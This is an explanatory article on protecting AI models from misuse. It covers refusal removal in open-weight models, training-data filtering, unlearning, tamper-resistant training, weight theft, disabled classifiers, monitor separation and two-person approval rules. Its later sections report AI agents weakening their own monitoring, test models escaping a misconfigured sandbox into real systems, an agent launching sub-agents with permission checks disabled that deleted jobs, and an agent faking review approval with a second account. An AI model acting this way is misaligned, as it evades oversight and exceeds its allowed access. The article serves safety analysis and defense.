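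Woodward nevertheless calls the public collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering the results to everyone goes further. He seems right about people with little skill or patience, who can now download a model they might never have modified themselves. The collection makes almost no difference to the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made much of this possible, told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customize a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

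Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, because whoever releases such a model loses control of it. The October takedown, for example, stopped new downloads from that page but didn't affect the copies people already had.

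## What can protect an open-weight model after release?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't repair or recall the copies people have downloaded. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Any technical protection meant to last has to be in the weights before they are released.

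Trained refusal is in the weights, but so is the knowledge it suppresses, and fine-tuning can undo the refusal. The alternative is a model that never acquired the knowledge, since removing its refusals would not expose it.

A developer can aim for that kind of ignorance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or by trying to erase the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Tamper-resistant training instead prepares the model so that later fine-tuning fails to bring out harmful answers. Casper and colleagues don't expect any of these methods to be absolute, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic aim is to increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed to do so.

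### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They first had another language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A search for these terms, which takes very little computation, cleared about 92% of the training documents because they contained too few of them. A small classifier could then read the rest and put back the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

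The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

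O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is a fairly small amount of training. The run took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than a tenth of a percent as much text as the models' original training. The researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect that getting good training material would be harder. The dataset and tests they borrowed, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need experts willing to help. Their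 expectation is plausible for biology, but nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a collection relates to the damage it would do.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. A model connected to a search engine could therefore fill some of the gaps by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a fair answer for isolated facts, but it is weaker if the user needs the passage explained or combined with twenty others.

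The models in this experiment were also small, had no chatbot training, and performed worse than other open models of their size. The tests measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a body of knowledge out of a model and make the model slow to relearn it, but it is harder to say how much safer this would make a leading model. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering.

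### What filtering can and can't keep out

Other attempts at filtering have worked less well. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss study as a case in which it was ineffective, though developers publish so little about how much they filter, and how, that comparisons are difficult. They conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science produces a more durable safeguard than removing a niche topic. (Several of them, including the two lead authors, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so this is not an outside verdict on it.)

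Filtering toxic text out of training data has also been disappointing. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained on filtered text and then taught to refuse were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen the toxic text. One explanation is that a model has to understand bad behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds only for dispositions, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which require no precise information. But a specific scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a model that never reads them has little to infer it from.

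Hacking fits neither description well. It involves facts about particular systems, but much of it is ordinary programming skill applied to somebody else's software.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative test of filtering to limit hacking ability comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, according to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's finding that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as this later training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming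 tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing that version with one trained without the removal. The models had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports scores for the older Kimi K3 and a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

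| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyberattack material removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed (not released) | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose 48 points above K3's, compared with 57 points without the removal. Most of the new hacking ability seems to have come from training in other things. A model that has learned to read a large program, form a theory about how it behaves and keep testing that theory can use the same skill to find a mistake that crashes the program or one that lets in an attacker. A developer can't filter that skill out and still have a good programming model.

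Moonshot's result doesn't rule out filtering as a protection against hacking. Moonshot started from a model that had already been through its first and largest stage of training, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever it had learned about security there, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Doing the same for hacking would be expensive at this scale, since a developer might find out only at the end of a long training run that its filter had failed. It is also unclear how quickly someone with the weights could train the missing nine or ten points back in, but plenty of the teaching material for hacking is public, unlike that for biological weapons.

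Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with existing models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard has a gap, because the public versions of those closed models come with classifiers and account bans. An attacker will want the best model that will actually do the work, and that can be an open model several months behind the frontier.

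### Unlearning

If the knowledge is already in the model, a developer can try to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a leading method called circuit breaking, which trains a small set of added weights to change the model's activations on text about the forbidden subject while leaving them unchanged on harmless text. The changed activations should be at right angles to the original ones, so that the rest of the model can no longer use them.

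Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, slightly better when the models could see all the options and slightly worse when they couldn't. Unlike filtering, it quickly stopped working under fine-tuning, even when the researchers trained the models on encyclopedia articles that had nothing to do with biological weapons. A company adapting such a model to its own documents could therefore undo the protection without noticing.

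Earlier unlearning methods have a similar record. Fine-tuning has consistently undone them within a few hundred steps, and often fewer. A likely reason is that training a finished model tends to change its behavior superficially and leave the old knowledge in place. A model that fails a test after unlearning may therefore still have most of the knowledge it seems to have lost.

Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering. A model trained this way struggled to use information on the forbidden subject even when the prompt contained the answer, a case where filtering is weak. Models with both protections resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either alone. But none of them resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information, and a determined attacker would presumably try combinations.

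Training the models on false biology did not help much either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then added them to the training data. They hoped this would make the correct information harder to teach later than if the models simply lacked it. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even incorrect documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

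### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training accepts that the model has the knowledge and tries to make refusal survive fine-tuning. The best-known method is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. At each step of training, the developer simulates a short burst of harmful fine-tuning and measures how harmful the model would become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will come out less harmful. If θ stands for the weights, training tries to minimize

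H(attack(θ)) + λR(θ)

where H is high if the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and R is high if the model has become worse at ordinary text. The number λ sets how much the developer cares about ordinary performance compared with resistance.

A later method, SEAM, tries to ensure that anyone who fine-tunes a model for harm also makes it worse at everything else. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that improves the answers it is training for. SEAM prepares the model so that the direction that improves harmful answers is opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers, with a cosine similarity as close to -1 as possible.

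Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that their method, TAR, was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. In December 2024 a team led by Xiangyu Qi, who had earlier shown how easily fine-tuning removes refusal, re-examined such defenses. O'Brien and colleagues report that Qi's team and a later study found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and its abilities in unrelated subjects. TAR trains a model to resist the attacks its developers simulated, but a real attacker can use others.

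Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have broken the best defenses in several hundred. To try to resolve this discrepancy, they ran a common test on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of them with added defenses. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, tried 40 variations for every pairing of model and tampering method, and kept the most harmful result. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

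An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. Without that condition, the results can mislead. One version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful after tampering, but its knowledge score had dropped from 59% to 18%, so its advice would have been of little use.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, a loss few customers would accept. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

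Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some held up better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against that attack, a carefully tuned version of a defense called Booster kept Qwen3-8B's score at 0.07, compared with 0.56 without it. On a Llama model, the same defense only lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.41. The weak attack is closer to what happens when a customer's data include a few harmful examples by accident than to what a determined attacker would do, so tamper-resistant training may be more useful against accidental harm than against deliberate attacks.

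An attacker may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from models defended by TAR or SEAM without further training, because the defenses had left the underlying knowledge in place. They proposed an additional training step that reduced the problem but did not solve it.

The evidence so far favors filtering, at least for knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents. The comparison is imperfect, though, because O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiment as too resource-intensive and delicate to run, and the *TamperBench* experiments cover only refusal-based defenses.

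### Tests before release

Because the protections in the weights are so uneven, a developer needs to know what its model can do without them. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before deciding to release it, but this was unusual. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published the month before that release, found no public evidence that the leading developers of open models were rigorously testing them with the safeguards removed. Meta generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

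The *TamperBench* results suggest that a developer learns very little if its model withstands one attack with one group of settings, since the worst result out of 40 attempts can be far worse than the first. The developer should also check that the altered model is still competent. Otherwise, it may withhold a model that tampering would have ruined anyway. Testing protects people only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result.

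Staged release gives a developer time to do so. The developer first offers the model through its own service, with classifiers and logs, and publishes the weights later if it finds nothing alarming. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which went online on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the most recent leading models at hacking. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they also found its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and other offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights.

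That may have been reasonable, given how far behind the model was. But eleven days is a short time to discover a problem, let alone retrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and an announced release date makes it harder to change plans. Staged release would be a more meaningful safeguard if developers stated in advance which results would lead them to withhold the weights.

### Hosts, governments and everyone else

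After release, protecting a model depends on people other than its developer. Platforms that share models can refuse to host versions built for attacks, although a takedown doesn't remove existing copies. Casper and colleagues want better ways of tracing models, so that researchers can see where an open model has spread and what people use it for. This is difficult because several people in different countries may each change a model slightly and pass it on. Tracing could help establish who was responsible for an attack and whether open models are causing the harm that people fear, but it would not prevent the attack.

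Governments could regulate the release itself. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. Another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, adds that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The exemption partly reflects a practical limit, since export rules cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

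The remaining defense is to make the targets harder to attack. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by several months, so software companies can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model of similar ability. These fixes work against every attacker, whichever model they use. But the process is slow, because many old systems get little attention from security experts, and a hospital may take months to install a fix that already exists. Biological threats are harder to defend against, because people can't protect themselves from a new pathogen the way they can patch a server.

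### Should developers release the weights?

Since anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, a developer has to decide as though it were publishing the model without them.

People who favor release can point to much of the research on this problem. Outsiders discovered how refusal works, and how easily it fails, by studying the internals of models they could download. Casper and colleagues are concerned about the risks, but they say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. The best reply is that most of this work doesn't require the newest and strongest model, and that developers could give researchers private access. But findings from old, small models may not apply to new, large ones, and a company that chooses who examines its models can exclude its critics.

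Moonshot's main argument is that open models help defenders. Many organizations have old software that rarely gets a security review, and with an open model they can examine it themselves without sending their code to another company. But a vetted defender can get much of the same help from a closed model, as Anthropic's arrangements for Mythos show. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. However, vetting favors large organizations in friendly countries. A small utility in a country that American companies don't serve may have no alternative to an open model.

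Supporters of open release also argue that if the only capable models are closed, a few companies and the governments over them decide who may use the technology. In June 2026 one US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every user in the world, which nobody could have done to a model people had already downloaded. Opponents of release answer that this is what worries them, because nobody could switch off a criminal's copy either. Better evidence is unlikely to settle this part of the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to fear criminals more than governments and companies.

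The claim that one more release changes little is easier to check. DeepSeek's model already beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, so withholding K3.1 Pro might have kept almost nothing from an attacker. But every developer can make the same argument, and many small gains for attackers can add up to a large one. Those gains are coming quickly. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long hacking sessions than GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier.

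The main argument for withholding weights is that a developer can always publish them later but can't take them back after release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Withholding weights probably only delays that misuse, because another company will publish a similar model within months or a thief will steal the closed weights. Defenders need that time to fix vulnerable software, but if they don't use it, the same attacks will just happen later.

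The answer should therefore depend on the type of harm. For biological weapons, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is cheap and seems to work moderately well, few customers need the missing knowledge, and the damage would be very hard to undo. A developer has little excuse for publishing a capable model without this filtering. Biologists would lose some help, though they could still put the papers they need in the prompt. For hacking, filtering removes much less of the danger, but defenders benefit from the same skills and can fix the vulnerabilities an attacker might exploit. The case for release is therefore stronger than in biology, but it weakens as open models improve faster than people install the fixes.

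## Which single points of failure lie outside the model?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can surround the model with classifiers, logs and account bans, but these safeguards share points of failure that jailbreak tests don't cover. They can all fail if the weights leak, if someone leaves the safeguards switched off, if the model can tamper with its own monitoring, or if one person can approve removing them.

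### Stolen weights

A single theft of a closed model's weights defeats all of these safeguards, because the thief can run the model without them, just as someone who downloads an open model can.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND that draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, shows why model weights are so attractive to thieves. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By RAND's count, a model that ranked among the best of its day has already leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice.

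RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories that include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. An attacker needs only one complete route to the weights, so strong defenses on one route don't make up for a gap on another. Even an otherwise comprehensive defense fails if there is a poorly guarded extra copy. If each of the 38 methods had an independent 1% chance of obtaining the weights, an attacker who tried them all would succeed about 32% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁸).

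RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. From the third level up, it also asks for a minimum number of independent layers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers | Example of a measure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Not specified | Tracking every copy of the weights |
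| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Hardware limits on how fast data can leave a system work because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes takes 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about whether to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

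In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a disclosure by the company, reports that Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and says no leading developer can currently stop them. This is roughly RAND's SL3, without protection against the most skilled insiders.

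Anthropic's stated aims are higher. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy calls for protection against insiders, recommends that the industry also protect against chief executives, and mentions SL4. Less is public about other companies' progress. In a July 2026 study of how to protect research insights, RAND said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the kinds of measures it lists for the lower levels.

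A lack of publicly known thefts would be weak reassurance, because advanced intrusions often go undiscovered for years. Anthropic also expects its own safeguards to increase the incentive to steal weights, as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers. Open models reduce this incentive for ordinary criminals, who can download a model only a few months behind, but a state that wants the strongest model still has a reason to steal it.

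### A safeguard that is switched off somewhere

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. Suppose it runs on 90% of traffic and misses 5% of the harmful requests it checks. If harmful requests are spread evenly across all traffic, 14.5% of them go undetected, made up of the 10% that are never checked and the 4.5% that the classifier misses. A user who knows which product lacks the classifier can send every harmful request through that product, and the classifier will catch none of them.

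Anthropic discovered such a gap in April 2026. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on this traffic since May 2025. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, often without screening that could stop even a less capable attacker.

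The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so two layers failed together and left no alert for anyone to review. Even a skillful attack on the classifier could not have revealed this on a product where the classifier was running.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly good evidence that the gap caused no disaster, but it depends on one model's ability to spot the dangerous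 conversations.

The mistake also affected Anthropic's assessment of its own safety. Its February 2026 risk report had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since revised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says it now considers other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

A dispute over election information shows how hard it can be for outsiders to confirm such gaps. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reported on tests in which about a third of Claude's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the tests said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, a missing safeguard doesn't explain the errors, although the two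 interfaces may still have had different protections.

Developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. The isolation of the test environment may then be all that protects outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards in a test, got into real computer systems. The test environment, which belonged to another organization, was supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a configuration mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic noticed the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

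Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Developers could also regularly send a known harmful request through every product and confirm that something blocks it. Keeping the log separate from the blocking would help too. Anthropic's later review found over a thousand transcripts to flag, so a working log would have had entries, and an empty one could have triggered an alarm.

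### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent that does an engineer's job often has an engineer's permissions, which may include the right to change the software that monitors it. It could turn off that software without intending to escape supervision, because disabling something that slows a task down or causes an error can look like an ordinary repair.

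The remedy is to keep a safeguard's controls out of reach of the system it monitors. The monitor runs on a separate system, under an account that the agent can't use, and stores records of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit or delete. Changing the monitor's settings requires a credential that only certain people hold. The agent's work also stops if the monitor stops receiving records, since otherwise blocking the records would hide the agent's actions just as deleting them would. An emergency stop, such as OpenAI's central halt system, needs the same separation.

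Software enforces the separation between accounts, so an attacker who takes over the underlying machine may be able to get around it. At SL4, RAND therefore no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and calls for hardware protection of the monitoring logs. It also calls for an automated system to look for anomalies in those logs, because protecting them is of little use if nobody examines them.

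In an incident described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company discovered the deletion from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from bypassing permissions, though its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters.

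Anthropic's long-term goal, which Mowshowitz quotes, is "eyes on everything". The company would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by people and models. That would close many gaps, but it would also make the logging system a more important target, because anyone who could switch it off would end all of that monitoring at once.

### When one person's approval is enough

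One person with the authority to change any of these protections can cause it to fail. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An outsider can bribe or blackmail an employee, place an accomplice in a job, or take over an employee's computer and pose as them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gotten a job at one of its contractor vendors.

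A two-person rule requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as copying the weights or exempting a product from a classifier. If one employee in a hundred would abuse that power, about one randomly chosen pair in 10,000 would consist of two such people. The benefit is much smaller if the first person can choose a friend as the second, or if the second approves everything without reading it. Anthropic lists two-party approval among its controls on access to the weights.

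The rule must also require two people, not just two accounts. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used a second account to fake approval. A company whose reviewers are AI agents could have a similar problem if one person, or one compromised agent, controls both the proposal and the review.

Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody controls every stage. For example, one engineer might write a change to a classifier, while someone from another team approves it and a third person controls the logs. A dishonest engineer could still propose a harmful change but could not approve it or erase the evidence. If Anthropic had required separate approval to stop the logging on its contractor platforms, one flag would probably not have disabled both safeguards.

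A written rule is not enough if people can get around it, as somebody did with xAI's review process when changing Grok's prompt in May 2025. At SL3, RAND recommends enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on staff to follow them. The system would then block any such change without a valid second approval.

Requiring two signatures slows down ordinary work, and could be dangerous in an emergency if the rule also applied to stopping a harmful model. A sensible arrangement requires two people to weaken a safeguard but lets one person tighten it or stop the model. This will occasionally lead to an unnecessary shutdown, which the company can reverse.

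Both rules are hardest to enforce against senior managers, who can pressure or replace the second approver, so it matters that Anthropic's recommendation on insiders includes the chief executive. At SL4, RAND calls for giving the security team the authority to refuse when others want to compromise security, but this does little if the executive it restrains can dismiss the team.

Outside evaluators can provide a check that doesn't depend on an employee's courage, but one company may still control whether the public sees their criticism. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted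 their review. Anthropic did neither, and they did not change their conclusions during its checks. They expect different terms for future work.

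## Do stacked safeguards fail independently?

The one-in-10,000 figure for a two-person rule comes from multiplying 1% by 1%, which is right only if one person being dishonest doesn't make the other more likely to be. The same assumption is common in discussions of AI safeguards. If an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% get past both when their misses are independent. But when both miss the same requests, 10% get past and the second classifier adds nothing.

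### The formula for two layers

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers that check the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of harmful cases that both let through:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. In the second, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and positive if their misses tend to coincide. The square root converts the correlation into a share of cases. For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.09, so a correlation of 0.4 adds 3.6 percentage points to the 1% from multiplication.

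| Correlation (ρ) | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches | Average attempts until one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% | 22 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10 |

The last column assumes that an attacker tries unrelated requests at random and that nobody bans the account.

A second layer still helps when its failures are correlated with the first layer's, but it helps less. Of every 100 harmful requests, the first layer lets 10 through. An independent second layer would stop nine of those, and one with a correlation of 0.4 stops between five and six. The correlated layer stops fewer requests for the same amount of computing, but it still cuts the number that get through by more than half.

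The removal test also uses the number in the third column, which can't be calculated from a layer's overall miss rate. In Anthropic's 2025 test, adding an output classifier cut harmful answers from 2% to 0.5%, so it caught three quarters of the harmful answers that got past the other safeguards. To tell whether that is better or worse than expected if the safeguards failed independently, one would also need to know the classifier's miss rate on its own.

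A low correlation between two layers' misses can be misleading when the layers differ in strength. If one layer misses 10% of cases and the other misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.33. At that value, the weaker layer misses every case the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing.

### Common-cause failure

Layers can fail together when one event disables them all. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Similarly, the flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both the blocking and the logging.

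A shared cause of failure can matter more than the quality of the layers, even if it is rare. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, but a configuration mistake leaves 1% of requests unchecked by either. The joint miss rate rises from 1% to about 2%. If the developer then improves both layers until each misses only 1%, the joint rate falls to 1.01%, compared with 0.01% without the mistake. Almost all the remaining misses come from the mistake, so improving the layers further would barely lower the rate.

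### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Layers can also fail on the same cases when no single event connects the failures. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a method in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method is supposed to work because separate teams should make different mistakes.

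To test that, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple missile defense system. The program had to use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

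The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Several compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one made an omission such as remembering that three points on a straight line can form an angle of zero degrees but forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought these mistakes were shared because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up.

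*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who disputed the experiment. The researchers had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works, and they limited the finding to the one problem they had tested.

### Why hard cases are enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) helps explain the result. It proves that separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs will tend to fail together.

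Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard to recognize, and each of two safeguard layers catches all the easy ones but misses half of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests. If the layers share no code or common fault, and their misses among the hard requests are unrelated, both layers miss a quarter of the hard requests, which is 5% of all harmful requests. That is five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates, because both layers' misses are concentrated in the hard requests.

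In general, when two layers find the same cases equally hard,

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. In the example it is 0.04, and adding 0.1² gives 0.05. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Correlated failures have a large effect on systems that need to be very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee used a hypothetical but plausible example in which inputs vary in difficulty and a single program fails on 2 in 10,000. Taking the majority answer of five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold.

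However, two layers of different kinds need not handle the same cases badly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the argument to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. In this version, the covariance replaces the variance. It is large if both systems handle the same cases badly, zero if there is no relationship, and negative if each system is strong where the other is weak. Two deliberately different layers could therefore, in principle, fail together less often than independent layers would, but only measurement can show whether a particular pair does.

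### AI programmers make shared mistakes too

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile defense experiment with AI agents instead of students. Using 23 models from several companies, the agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 of which passed the initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

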